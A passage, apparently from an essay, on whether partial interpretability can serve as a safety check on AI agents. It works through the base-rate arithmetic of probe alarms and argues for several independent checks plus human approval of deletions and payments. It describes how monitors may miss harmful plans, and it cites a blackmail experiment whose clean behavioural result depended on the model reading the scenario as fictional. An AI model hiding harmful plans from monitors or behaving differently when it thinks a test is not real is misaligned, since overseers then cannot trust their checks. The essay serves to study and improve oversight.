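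He nevertheless doubts that the field must wait for detailed and exhaustive explanations. He argues that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already. That seems right for tasks such as finding leads, where someone can check the answer by other means. It is less convincing for a guarantee, because an approximate account may be wrong only in the case the guarantee has to cover.

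### Presence and absence

In an April 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that a brain scan supports their side, since it shows which regions are active without tracing a thought from neuron to neuron. But doctors often order scans to check that nothing is wrong, and partial methods have the most difficulty with this. When a reliable detector responds, there is probably something to investigate, but when it doesn't, the property may be absent or the detector may have missed it.

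Suppose there is a 10% chance that an agent has a harmful plan. A check detects 80% of such plans and raises a false alarm for 5% of harmless agents. After an alarm, the chance of a harmful plan rises to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045), or 64%. Without an alarm, it falls to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.855), or about 2.3%. Neither result proves whether the agent has a harmful plan. If only one agent in 1,000 had a harmful plan, the chance would be below 2% even after an alarm.

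A decision doesn't require certainty, however. A company might be willing to let the agent work unattended if the risk is below 0.5%. One check that finds nothing isn't enough, but if three such checks make independent mistakes and all find nothing, the risk falls to about 0.1%, and the company can go ahead. The best argument for settling for partial understanding is that several imperfect checks can justify an action even when no one can explain the agent as a whole.

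This estimate assumes that the three checks are independent. If they always agree, the second and third add nothing and the risk stays at 2.3%. A linear probe, an SAE and the J-lens all use directions in the same activations, so they may miss a plan for the same reason. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that J-space monitoring is sufficient, partly because a harmful behaviour might become automatic with enough training and no longer pass through the J-space. Monitoring could also miss a plan that depends on a concept no single token names.

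The 80% figure is also hard to establish. Researchers can measure it on models with flaws they planted, but an accidental flaw may look different inside the network. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as one risk of using interpretability for safety.

Different kinds of checks are more likely to make different mistakes. A company could combine a probe with tests of what the agent does, a search of its training data and a review of its execution logs. This can be better than adding another probe, as the blackmail experiment shows. The behavioural test found no threats, but an intervention on the activations showed that this result depended partly on the model representing the situation as fictional. The company could also require a person to approve any deletion or payment, which would limit the damage from a plan that every check had missed.
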